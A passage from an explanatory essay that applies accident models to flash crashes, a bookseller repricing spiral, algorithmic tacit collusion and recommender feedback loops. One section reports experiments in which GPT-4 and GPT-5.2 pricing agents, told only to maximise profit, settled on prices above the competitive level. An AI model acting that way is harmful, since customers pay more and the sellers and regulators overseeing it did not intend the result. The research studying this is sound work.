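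The price bands introduced after 2010 pause trading for five minutes if orders stay at the edge of a band for fifteen seconds. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, explain that the bands let large companies' shares and actively traded funds move up to 10 per cent from a reference price in the first fifteen minutes of the day, and up to 5 per cent for most of the rest. The SEC counted 1,278 pauses on the morning of 24 August 2015, including 1,058 in 327 funds and similar products, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*.

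A pause gives buyers time to arrive when a price is falling too fast, but the rule also applied to prices that were rising back to a sensible level. For example, with a 5 per cent band, a fund that has dropped to $70 although its holdings are worth $95 can rise only to $73.50 before trading pauses. If trading resumes each time at the price where it stopped, there are six pauses before $95 comes within the band, so a correction that buyers would have made in seconds takes half an hour.

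A real fund, RSP, which divides its money equally among the S&P 500 companies, behaved much like this. According to a FactSet analyst quoted in InvestmentNews' *Wild market volatility puts fresh focus on workings of ETFs*, it traded for nearly an hour only in bursts of 15 to 30 seconds between pauses. The rule would produce bursts of that length if the price reached the edge of the band almost at once and stayed there for fifteen seconds. WisdomTree, which issues such funds, confirms in *ETFs* (2016) that pauses occurred during the recovery as well as the fall. It also argues that the pauses made it impossible to value collections of shares, though it has an interest in blaming the rule instead of the product.

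Only 220 of the pauses were in securities other than funds and similar products, while most of the NYSE's S&P 500 companies had not opened by 9:35. Late openings therefore probably did more than pauses to hide the value of funds' holdings, and the pauses mainly delayed the funds' return to a reasonable price. InvestmentNews also mentions two findings that limit the argument: four-fifths of these products did not pause once, and the fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index was extremely volatile even though all Nasdaq-listed shares had opened on time. Heavy selling into a thin order book could therefore be enough by itself to cause such volatility. The funds' order books were more than 90 per cent thinner than usual in the opening minutes.

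Gerig and Murphy compared 231 funds that paused with 695 that did not. The quarter of funds with the biggest jumps in volume were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest, and the quarter with the biggest drops in liquidity were five times as likely as the quarter with the smallest. This helps explain which funds had extreme price moves, but they used pauses only as a sign of such moves, so their results cannot show whether one pause made the next more likely. An economist could test this by comparing funds whose prices stayed at the edge of the band for slightly less than fifteen seconds with funds whose prices stayed there slightly longer and that therefore had to pause.

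A second safeguard, the market-wide circuit breaker, did not operate. It was meant to stop all American share trading for fifteen minutes if the S&P 500 index fell 7 per cent. The shares in the index were down by about 8 per cent at current prices, but the published index never fell more than about 5 per cent. The company that calculates it uses prices from each share's main exchange, so shares that the NYSE had not yet opened still counted at Friday's price. In STAMP terms, the circuit breaker had an out-of-date process model. Craig Donohue of CME had worried in 2010 about calculating indices while individual shares were halted, and late openings created much the same problem.

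It is less clear whether a market-wide halt would have helped, since SPY was recovering by 9:40 and a halt might have held prices near their lowest point. The case is still a good example of a component interaction accident. The NYSE opened its shares slowly, the index company used the official prices and the circuit breaker tracked the index, all as their rules required. A flawless replacement for any one of them would have behaved the same way. This classification is also more certain than for the Flash Crash, because these rules were public.

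Exchanges responded by changing how the safeguards connect. According to Global X, another fund company, the bands now start from the previous day's closing price and apply throughout the day, and exchanges reopen shares after a pause in a standard way. The pauses remain, and the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes the same timing for them.

### Sterling, 7 October 2016

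Shortly after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, the pound fell by almost 9 per cent against the dollar in less than forty seconds. A committee of central bank officials at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, investigated the fall. Currencies trade on about 60 or 70 platforms with no shared record of trades, so the committee relied mainly on anonymous trade data from two of them, the Thomson Reuters platform and CME's futures exchange.

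*The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (BIS, 2017) describes the first eight seconds of the pound's fall as orderly. From 00:07:03, heavy selling pushed the pound from $1.26 to just under $1.25, while buying and selling prices stayed close together. At 00:07:15, a CME safeguard paused sterling futures for ten seconds because the price had moved too quickly. Buying and selling prices on the ordinary currency market then spread apart, and the pound fell faster. By 00:07:34 it had reached $1.20 and several platforms had no buyers left. Seven seconds later, someone sold pounds at $1.1491. The price returned to between $1.20 and $1.22 within half a minute, and by 00:20 it had settled about 2.2 per cent below its starting point.

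CME's safeguards stopped or restricted futures trading for much of this time. After the first pause, the futures price hit its lower limit for the day, and for two minutes nobody could trade below it. Trading then halted for two minutes and later paused again for ten seconds. The committee thought these interruptions might have made matters worse, because some market makers rely on the futures market to set their own prices and hedge their positions. It could not separate this effect from the effect of the price fall itself.

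In 2010, CME paused the whole E-Mini market, and a recovery followed. In 2016, it paused only the pound futures, while pounds kept trading on dozens of other platforms whose market makers had just lost a source of prices. Treasury futures recovered in 2014 without any halt. Together the three events suggest that a market can recover without a halt, that a halt does not guarantee a recovery, and that halting only part of a market may do harm.

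Much of the selling may have been automatic. Banks that have sold currency options often need to sell pounds when the pound falls, to keep their position balanced. Those sales can lower the price further and require more sales, creating a positive feedback loop. Investors' stop-loss orders can have the same effect. Using data from twelve banks, the committee estimated that option hedging and client orders could have required sales of up to £3.5 billion, compared with total trading of just over £2 billion on the two platforms between 00:05 and 00:15.

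That estimate also provides a partial test of the explanation. The committee calculated it from the banks' positions the evening before, and the potential selling levelled off at about the price where the pound stopped falling. If hedging had been unimportant, there would be no particular reason for the two prices to match. The evidence is indirect, because banks can delay hedging and probably did not make all of the sales.

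Nobody found what started the fall. The *Financial Times* article on Brexit that early reports blamed appeared ten seconds after the selling began and contained nothing new. The committee could not rule out a typing error or manipulation. More than a year later, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority still had no precise answer, but its *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* reports that investment banks and other dealers amplified the fall by leaving the market.

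Such departures did more damage because of the hour. Few people trade pounds when it is midnight in London, and some of those on duty elsewhere had less experience with the currency and less freedom to take risks. Bank of England staff estimated that the gap between buying and selling prices widened about seven times as much at night as by day for the same increase in volatility. But the estimate used only a few days of data, and volatility and volume explained little of the variation in that gap.

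### The yen, 3 January 2019

The yen's flash event also happened in a quiet hour, between the close of business in New York and the opening of Tokyo. Japanese banks were on holiday for New Year. Apple had just lowered its revenue forecast, and the yen was rising slowly. At 9:36 a.m. in Sydney, it gained 3 per cent against the US dollar in about thirty seconds. The gap between buying and selling prices widened from about 0.02 yen to between one and three yen. The Australian dollar then fell by 3 per cent against the US dollar within about two minutes. Both currencies reversed about half of their moves within minutes and more over the next hour.

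The Reserve Bank of Australia's *The Recent Japanese Yen Flash Event* (2019) names three likely factors. The first is that many small Japanese investors were holding currencies that paid more interest than the yen. Their brokers close such positions automatically once losses reach a limit, and closing them means buying yen. A rise in the yen can therefore force purchases that raise it further and push more investors over their limits.

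The second factor was the shortage of traders at that hour, and the third was trading programs. Some programs that normally supply liquidity switch off in unusual conditions, and others follow the price, buying as it rises and selling as it falls. The Reserve Bank of Australia stresses that firm conclusions are difficult because currency trading takes place on so many platforms. It tentatively attributes the recovery to people at banks and investment institutions who decided to buy Australian dollars, which steadied the price and may have allowed market-making programs to switch back on.

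### A basket worth $444 billion

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed the value into the order form's field for the number of index units instead of the field for the basket's value. The software created a basket worth $444 billion, which implies that it read 58 million as a number of units worth about $7,700 each.

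According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader received 711 warnings in a single pop-up window that showed only the first 18 lines, and overrode every warning that could be overridden. Limits that nobody could override stopped $248 billion of the basket, and the trading system then blocked seven more orders. The remaining $189 billion went to a program designed to sell it in small pieces over the rest of the day. Further controls suspended many of these orders, but the program had sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest, fourteen minutes after placing the order. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4 per cent below its previous close within five minutes. Meanwhile, Citigroup staff were searching the news to find out why prices had dropped.

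Citigroup lost $48 million, and the FCA fined the firm £27.8 million. A second British regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), fined it another £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024). This was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the PRA.

By the working test this was a component failure accident, because the trader did not enter the order as intended. A correctly entered order would have sold $58 million of shares without anyone noticing. A linear account explains the start of the accident very well. The Swiss cheese model explains why the error got through, because the London desk had no absolute limit on the value of a basket, although the New York desk had had one since 2013. The team that normally monitored such orders had handed over its duties because of staff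 leave, and the replacement team did not pass on the alerts.

Systemic questions are still useful here. An analyst using CAST would ask why overriding the warnings seemed reasonable to the trader, and part of the answer is plausibly that the window buried the important messages among hundreds of others. The FCA also criticised the window's design. The FCA did not explain why sales of $1.4 billion across thirteen countries coincided with such a large fall in prices, but a case against one firm does not require an explanation of how the market behaved.

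### What "no single cause" can mean

The other inquiries reached less definite conclusions, partly because they had different evidence and different tasks.

| Event | Main evidence | Explanation given | Accident model it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasuries, 2014 | Trades by identified firms on the main platforms | Several findings that together help explain the conditions | Epidemiological, with some systemic elements |
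| US shares and funds, 2015 | Prices, orders and pauses across exchanges | How openings, pauses and the index worked under strain | Systemic |
| Sterling, 2016 | Anonymous trades on two platforms and data from twelve banks | A combination of triggers, vulnerabilities and amplifiers | Epidemiological for the vulnerabilities, systemic for the amplifiers |
| Yen, 2019 | Prices, public data on investors' positions and conversations with traders | Three likely factors | Mostly epidemiological |
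| European shares, 2022 | One firm's records | A typing error and weak controls | Linear and epidemiological |

The BIS press release *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017) attributed the fall to "a range of factors" instead of a single driver. That wording could mean that investigators found the first large seller and decided it mattered little, or that they never found it. The Treasury inquiry is closer to the first case, because its staff could identify the firms and still saw no exceptional order, though they had no data on the bonds that dealers trade directly with customers.

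The sterling inquiry is closer to the second. Its data were anonymous, and the BIS admitted that a mistaken order on another platform might not appear in them. Investigators with the same kind of evidence about 2 May 2022 might have blamed a public holiday, a thin order book and highly reactive trading programs. All three could have been relevant, but the investigators would still have missed the $444 billion basket.

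A list of factors is also hard to act on unless it includes how much each one mattered. "Low liquidity" appears in accounts of almost every flash event, but most nights with low liquidity have no flash event. The sterling committee's estimate of option hedging is more useful because supervisors could measure that quantity in advance. The SEC's account of 2015 is even more useful, since each link it describes is a published rule that someone can change.

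Such lists often include similar trading programs as a possible cause. The BIS committee wrote that officials still had a fairly limited understanding of widespread automated trading and had made little progress in predicting flash events. Like Min and Borch, it worried about the combined effect of cautious firms, which might respond to each event by making their programs quicker to withdraw from the market. It favoured controls that help trading programs handle the loss of a public source of prices.

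The trading programs responded differently. During the fall in sterling, some firms stayed in the market but widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, while others withdrew for two to thirty minutes. In the Treasury market, principal trading firms cut the size of their orders and banks widened the gap between their prices. Each response reduced how much others could buy or sell near the current price. Variety among trading programs therefore gives little protection if most are designed to take less risk when prices move sharply.

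## Pricing algorithms that respond to one another

The trading programs in flash events respond to one another within fractions of a second. Shops' pricing programs may do so only once a day, but they can still drive a price to an absurd level if nobody is watching.

### A $23 million book about flies

In April 2011, a researcher in biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic on developmental biology. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how Eisen kept checking the page until he found the pattern in the prices.

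Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other seller, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Bordeebook's price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97, again about 1.27 times profnath's price.

Eisen could only guess at the sellers' reasons. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest by a tiny margin. He thought bordeebook probably had no copy and hoped that buyers would pay extra for a seller with more good reviews. In that case, bordeebook would have to buy the book elsewhere to fill an order, so its price had to be well above profnath's. Each rule makes sense as long as the other seller's price doesn't change.

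### Why the price kept rising

Let *B* be bordeebook's starting price, *a* profnath's multiplier and *b* bordeebook's multiplier. Profnath sets its price at *aB*, and bordeebook then sets its own at *abB*. Each round therefore multiplies bordeebook's price by *ab*, and after *n* rounds it is *B*(*ab*)ⁿ. The price shrinks towards zero if *ab* is below 1 and grows without limit if *ab* is above 1. Here *ab* is 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so the price rises by about 27 per cent a round and doubles roughly every three rounds.

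A book that starts at $35 passes $23.7 million in the 57th round, after about eight weeks at one round a day. Nobody recorded the real starting price, but starting at $106 would shorten the climb by only about five rounds. The formula also fits the prices Eisen saw. January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), citing CNN, dates his observations from 8 to 18 April. Bordeebook's price was about $2.2 million when he first looked, and ten daily rounds would raise it to $23.7 million.

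The rise would stop if either seller changed its multiplier enough to bring *ab* down to 1 or less. Bordeebook would have had to cut its mark-up from 27 per cent to 0.17 per cent, which is too little for a seller who has to buy the book first. Or profnath would have had to undercut bordeebook by at least 21 per cent. If *ab* is below 1, prices fall. Two sellers who each charged 0.9983 times the other's price would halve their prices in about 200 rounds, so they would need a minimum price.

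A price cap is a better solution, and it works even if only one seller sets one. If profnath had refused to charge more than $200, bordeebook's price would have stopped at about $254. If bordeebook had set the same cap, profnath's price would have stopped at $199.66.

A human check also works, but only if somebody keeps checking. With one round of repricing a day, a seller who looked once a week would find the price about five times higher each time. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) credits profnath with noticing the problem. But resetting the price did not change bordeebook's multiplier, and a week later the computing newsletter AskWoody found bordeebook's copy on sale for $976.98. By then it was the only new copy listed, so something other than the original pair of rules may have produced that price.

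By the working test, this was a component interaction accident. Both programs apparently did what their owners wanted, and a fault-free copy of either would have behaved the same way. Eisen points out that neither program had a "sanity check" on its prices, but adding one would improve the design rather than repair a malfunction. The classification is slightly uncertain because Eisen inferred the programs' rules from their prices. The harm was slight, since anyone could still buy a used copy for $35.54. In Perrow's terms the coupling was loose, because hours passed between price changes and either seller could have stepped in, but the delay didn't help while nobody was watching the prices.

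### High prices without an agreement

A more serious worry is that pricing programs keep ordinary prices moderately too high, which customers may never notice. Economists compare prices with two benchmarks. At the competitive price, neither seller could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. The monopoly price is what one owner of both firms would charge. In the simulated market that several of these researchers use, an item costs 1 to make, the competitive price is about 1.47, and the monopoly price is about 1.92.

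On one common scale for sales, each seller earns about 22 a round at the competitive price and 34 at the monopoly price. But if one seller alone cuts its price from the monopoly level of 1.92 to 1.65, it earns about 41 that round and its rival only about 20. The incentive to undercut normally keeps prices down. Prices can stay high if each seller expects the other to respond to a cut with low prices of its own. Economists call that response "punishment" and high prices sustained this way without an agreement "tacit collusion".

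Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether programs could learn tacit collusion by themselves. They used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table with a row for every pair of prices the two sellers might have charged in the last round and a column for every price it could charge now. With 15 possible prices, the table has 225 rows and 15 columns. Each entry estimates the total profit, present and future, from charging that price in that situation. After each round the program updates one entry:

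new value = (1 − *α*) × old value + *α* × (profit just earned + 0.95 × best value in the next row)

The learning rate *α*, which was 0.15 in the main experiment, determines how much the latest result counts. The factor 0.95 makes later profits count slightly less than earlier ones. At first the program chooses prices at random to gain experience, and over time it more often chooses the price with the highest value in the table. It starts with no knowledge of the market and no instruction to collude.

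The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings. They normally ended a session once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. On a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 100 is the monopoly profit, the average profit was between 70 and 90, depending on the settings.

High prices alone do not prove collusion, since programs that had learned badly might also charge too much. The researchers therefore took pairs of trained programs, forced one to cut its price for a single round, and let the other respond as it had learned. In pairs that had settled at a price of 1.78, the other program cut its price by about 13 per cent, to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the program forced to cut its price ended up worse off.

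The response to small cuts is especially good evidence of punishment. When the researchers forced a cut from 1.78 to 1.66, both programs priced even lower in the next round, at about 1.54 and 1.58. Programs that were drifting back to their usual price would have started raising their prices. The researchers also removed the programs' memory of past prices, which makes punishment impossible, and most of the extra profit disappeared.

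These programs could see every price their rival charged. In a follow-up paper, *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues found that Q-learning programs can also learn to collude with less information. Their price wars then sometimes start by mistake, after a chance fall in demand.

### German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for a similar effect in a real market. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, but no public record shows which stations adopted it. The researchers therefore looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly its prices followed the cost of crude oil and the local weather. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, explain in *Algorithmic Pricing and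 Competition* that a station counted as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks. About a fifth of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

Stations that adopted the software may have differed from other stations in ways that also affected their margins, the part of the price above cost. To reduce this problem, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict adoption by each of its stations. They reasoned that a brand's headquarters may have helped its stations pay for the software.

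Adopting a pricing algorithm raised margins by roughly 15 per cent, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and then by almost 40 per cent compared with markets where none had. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because an earlier working paper by Assad and colleagues gave lower figures of 9 per cent for adopters in general and 28 per cent for two-station markets where both adopted.

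The most persuasive finding is that margins did not rise at stations without competitors. If the software had raised margins by predicting demand better, those stations should have benefited too. In markets where every station had adopted the software, stations also became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut, but no more likely to respond to a price rise. This resembles the punishment in the simulations, though ordinary price matching would look much the same.

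Nobody outside the industry knows whether neighbouring stations used the same company's software. If they did, the supplier may have linked their prices, for example by using data from all the stations, and the programs would not have been independent.

### Language models that set prices

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put language models into the same kind of simulated market. Two GPT-4 agents set prices against each other for 300 rounds. Before each round, each agent received its costs, the notes it had written for itself, and a record of up to 100 earlier rounds showing both agents' prices and its own sales and profits. The agents could communicate only through prices. The researchers instructed them to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

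The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One version repeated that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability. The other encouraged it to try risky or aggressive options and mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits.

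An agent's written plans also affected its prices. The researchers returned to early rounds of finished runs, erased the agent's notes and replaced its plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices rose by an average of 0.039, on a scale where the competitive and monopoly prices are about 0.45 apart. A sentence about undercutting the competitor lowered them by 0.038. The researchers erased the notes in both cases, so the erasure alone cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions. The effects are small, but they show that text about avoiding a price war helps keep prices up.

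The evidence of punishment is weaker than in the Q-learning experiments. After a rival cut its price by 0.10, an agent with the profit-focused instructions lowered its own by about 0.01 in the next round, and an agent with the other instructions by about 0.002. These are averages from ordinary play, in which large cuts may have been rare. Forcing an agent to cut its price, as Calvano and colleagues did, would test for punishment more directly.

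### How far the experiments apply to real markets

Q-learning is very slow. At the midpoint of the settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, programs took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, which is about eight years if prices change every five minutes. Profits start to rise well before then, and a firm could train its program in a simulation first. But when the researchers paired trained programs with new rivals, the profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 on their scale, so most of what a program had learned applied only to its old rival. The profit gain then recovered in much less time than the original training had taken.

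This objection largely doesn't apply to language models, which come already trained. Fish and colleagues found high prices within 300 rounds. In February 2026, they repeated the profit-focused version with GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. The average price was 1.79, still far above 1.47.

Profits in that rerun averaged 27.2, which is about 43 on the scale from competitive to monopoly profit. GPT-4 reached about 55 with the instructions that mentioned undercutting, which were supposed to be the more competitive ones. The newer model still charged too much, but it gained less from doing so. One rerun cannot show a trend, although Fish and colleagues also cite their own 2025 work, which found the same tendency to overcharge, to varying degrees, in Anthropic's and Google's models.

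The simulated markets are also much simpler than real ones. With three sellers instead of two, the Q-learning programs' profit gain fell from 85 to 64, and with four it fell to 56. Collusion weakened most when an extra seller entered and left at random, because punishments became mild and price cuts were often profitable. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their market leaves out many complexities of real markets.

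Some newer research studies other kinds of market. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which firms run by language models sold several products and divided the market between them without communicating directly. It also cites work from 2026 in which shopping platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of customers' language-model shopping agents. The best evidence here from a real market still comes from German petrol.

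Results also depend on design choices that look minor. Fish and colleagues cite a study by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, who found that Q-learning programs can behave very differently if they are designed to take into account that demand falls as the price rises. GPT-4's behaviour likewise differed between the two versions of its instructions. It is therefore risky to predict prices in a particular market from an experiment, and a seller could unknowingly cause or reduce the problem by changing a sentence in the instructions.

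### Two kinds of feedback loop

An investigator using a linear model would do reasonably well with the fly book. They would trace the problem to bordeebook's mark-up or to the missing cap, and fixing either would have worked. With tacit collusion, the same investigator would look for a meeting, a message or an instruction that started it. Clark and Ershov point out that competition authorities do something similar when they look for explicit communication between firms. The Q-learning experiments involved no such meeting, message or instruction.

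The Swiss cheese model explains why the book's price rose so far. Neither seller had a price cap, nobody reviewed the listings, and Amazon displayed a book for $23 million. A defence at any of these points could have stopped the rise. An investigator of tacit collusion could also list weak defences, such as compliance staff who do not understand their firm's pricing program. But the model describes an error passing through holes in the defences, and tacit collusion can arise without any program making an error.

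A systemic model can treat both cases as feedback loops. The booksellers' programs formed a positive loop, whereas tacit collusion relies on a negative one, in which the programs' responses to a price cut eventually bring prices back to where they were. An alarm for sudden price movements, like those used on financial exchanges, would therefore not detect the collusion, because the harm comes from stable prices.

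An investigator using a systemic accident model would also ask how each program learns its rivals' prices. Germany, France and Spain have introduced rules on publishing petrol prices. In Germany, at least, pricing software can use the published data to monitor rivals and detect a price cut immediately. Publishing less might not prevent collusion, however, because Q-learning programs have learned to collude with incomplete information.

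Slowing the programs down is another possible remedy. In the simulated market, a seller that cuts its price from 1.92 to 1.65 gains about 7 a round until its rival responds. If the rival had to wait ten rounds, the cut would bring in ten times as much before the rival responded. But Calvano and colleagues mention theoretical and experimental work suggesting that sellers may coordinate more easily if they have to keep a price for some time.

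Testing the programs is more promising. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could obtain a firm's pricing program and run it in a simulation of its industry. Clark and Ershov propose testing programs before firms use them and flagging any that punish price cuts to keep prices high. This resembles a hazard analysis with STPA. For a language model, the authority would also have to test the firm's exact instructions.

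### Can profitable harm be an accident?

Leveson defines an accident as an unplanned and unacceptable loss, which leaves open whether tacit collusion counts as one. Fish and colleagues imagine merchants who have no wish to collude. One of them might ask a language model whether it would lead them into collusion, as the researchers asked GPT-4 in 2024, and receive a clear no. Several such merchants could then end up with collusive prices that none of them had planned, even though all had acted in good faith.

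Whether high prices are an unacceptable loss depends on who is asked. A STAMP analysis begins with a list of losses to prevent. Customers would put high prices on that list, but the sellers would not, since their programs worked as intended and they earned more. Clark and Ershov explain that the law does not settle the disagreement, because in most countries a firm that adopts pricing software on its own breaks no competition law, even if prices rise.

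From the customers' point of view, it seems reasonable to call the harm an accident as long as the sellers are unaware of it. Once a seller understands that its margins have risen because the programs discourage price cuts, and keeps using its program, the high prices are a business decision. Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department took a stricter line in a 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote: "'The model did it' is not compliance."

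In practice a seller may never reach that point, because higher profits look like proof that the software works. Profnath had a reason to correct its price, since nobody was going to pay millions for the book, but a petrol station with a rising margin doesn't, so any investigation would have to come from outside. In 2018 Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government on competition, proposed a possible way to change that incentive. If evidence of algorithmic collusion grew, firms involved in prohibited conduct might have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed to it.

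## Recommender systems and the users who train them

A pricing program responds to other programs. A recommender system, the software that chooses which videos, posts or products to display, responds to people, and they respond to it in turn. The result is a loop:

1. The system selects a few items from a large stock and shows them to a user.
2. The user chooses among those items, without seeing the ones the system left out.
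3. The company adds the choice to the data from which the system learns.
4. The system makes its next selection using the new data.

The selection may narrow as the loop repeats, because the system collects evidence only about items it has shown. The user's tastes may also shift if watching one kind of video makes the user want more of it. Neither effect requires a malfunction. Many critics of social media fear that this loop makes people's political views more extreme or more hostile.

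### A model with two kinds of video

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models the loop mathematically. At step *t*, *μₜ*(*a*) is the user's interest in item *a*, which can be positive or negative. The system's internal estimate, *θₜ*, determines which items it shows. The user's response, *cₜ*, is 1 for a click and 0 for no click.

In the simulations, a user with interest *μ* in an item clicks on it with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*μ*)), so a user with an interest of 0 clicks half the time. A click raises the user's interest in that item by an amount *δ*, and ignoring the item lowers it by the same amount. Interest in items the system doesn't show stays the same.

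Suppose a site has only cooking and cycling videos, and a new user's interest in each is 0. The system estimates interest perfectly and always shows the kind with the higher value. Let *δ* be 0.5, which is much larger than in the researchers' simulations but keeps the example short. The system breaks the first tie at random and shows a cooking video. If the user clicks on it, and then on the next few, the numbers change like this:

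| Cooking clicks in a row | Interest in cooking | Chance of clicking on the next cooking video | Chance that cooking stays ahead for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 53% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 73% | 85% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 82% | 97% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 88% | over 99% |

As long as cooking stays ahead, the system shows no cycling videos. The user's interest in cycling is still 0, so they would click on half of any cycling videos they were shown, but the site's records contain no evidence of this. A second user with identical tastes might see a cycling video first and end up being shown only cycling videos.

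Jiang and colleagues separate two effects that people often confuse. They define an echo chamber as the change in a user's interests caused by repeated exposure, such as the rise from 0 to 2 for cooking. A filter bubble is the limited selection of content a user is shown, such as the absence of cycling videos. They call a user's interests "degenerate" if their distance from the starting point has no upper bound. In weak degeneracy, the distance eventually passes any given bound but may fall back below it, while in strong degeneracy it eventually stays above any given bound.

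In one simulation, a user saw five items at a time from a stock of 100. All the recommenders except a random one soon narrowed the selection to about five items. A recommender with perfect knowledge of the user's current interests changed those interests faster than two that had to learn from clicks, so in this model a more accurate recommender does more harm. The recommender that changed interests fastest chose the items whose clicks raised interest the most, which also produced the most clicks in the long run. The best remedies were to keep adding new items and to keep showing some at random. However, adding a little randomness to the perfectly informed recommender made matters worse, because it led the recommender to items that raised the user's interest more.

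These results depend heavily on what the model assumes about people. In a simpler version, interest changes by *kμ* + *b* at each step, where *k* and *b* are constants. If *k* is positive, interest usually moves away from its starting point without limit. If *k* is between −2 and 0, as it might be for someone who gets bored, interest settles at −*b*/*k* however often the system shows the item. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe interests directly, so it is hard to know which version describes real users.

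*Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) objects that the model treats users and items as independent of one another. Collaborative filtering, a common recommendation method, suggests items that similar people have chosen, so each user's clicks also affect what others see.

### Simulated users who become alike

An earlier simulation did connect the users. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated 100 users who were given ten new items in each round and chose one. It compared several common kinds of recommender with a random one and an "ideal" one that had full information about what each user would enjoy. The users' tastes never changed, so any effect came from the selection and the training data.

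The researchers measured the overlap between two users' choices by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one of them had chosen. If two users each chose ten items and had five in common, the overlap is 5/15, or 0.33. When the researchers trained the recommenders only once, the overlap rose slightly above its level under the ideal recommender and then fell back. When they retrained the recommenders in every round, using choices that earlier recommendations had influenced, the overlap kept growing. Users' enjoyment of their choices did not rise to match. Those who enjoyed their choices least tended to have the most overlap with their nearest neighbour, possibly because the recommenders represented unusual tastes poorly.

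Part of this result depends on the measure. Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the user the recommender rated most similar, and those ratings changed with every retraining. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) instead paired users by their true tastes and found that not every recommender made users more alike than the ideal one did. But Chaney and colleagues also paired users at random, which doesn't depend on the ratings, and every recommender except the random one still increased the overlap. The evidence that the whole simulated population became more alike is therefore stronger than the evidence about close neighbours.

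There is some sign of narrowing on a real site, the film site MovieLens. A 2014 analysis by Nguyen and others, cited by Jiang and colleagues, found that both the recommendations and the films people engaged with became less varied over time. A narrower choice of films is a mild harm, however, and most experiments on large platforms have been about politics.

### Bots that follow YouTube's recommendations

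People who watch extreme videos also receive extreme recommendations, but this doesn't show which came first. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) compared what real people watched with what they would have watched by following YouTube's recommendations.

The researchers started with the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans from October 2021 to December 2022 and selected 125 viewing histories, most of them from heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each history, four automated accounts watched the same first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One account then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations, one taking the top sidebar suggestion, one a random sidebar suggestion and one a random homepage suggestion.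 With repetitions, the experiment produced 1,304 runs.

On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the account that copied the real person. The difference was small for centrist viewers and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. Viewing showed no sign of becoming more extreme during a run.

In a second experiment, accounts switched from a far-right viewer's history to a moderate viewer's. Far-right suggestions had almost disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, although a few remained on the homepage after 90. The recommendations responded quickly to what an account watched, as the loop requires, but they did not push the account further in the same direction.

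These results apply only to recent versions of YouTube. The company changed its recommender in 2019 and claimed that this reduced the time people spent watching "borderline" content and harmful misinformation by 50 to 70 per cent. Researchers can't recreate the earlier version to check whether it was worse.

A more basic limit is that automated accounts have no tastes to change, so in Jiang and colleagues' terms, the experiment tests for a filter bubble, not an echo chamber. The real people had also been using YouTube with its recommendations switched on. If those recommendations had already changed someone's tastes, the study would count the changed tastes as the person's own preference.

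### Changing the feed on Facebook and Instagram

Researchers need real users to test for an echo chamber. During the 2020 American election, academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, on several experiments. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some users a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes did not measurably change.

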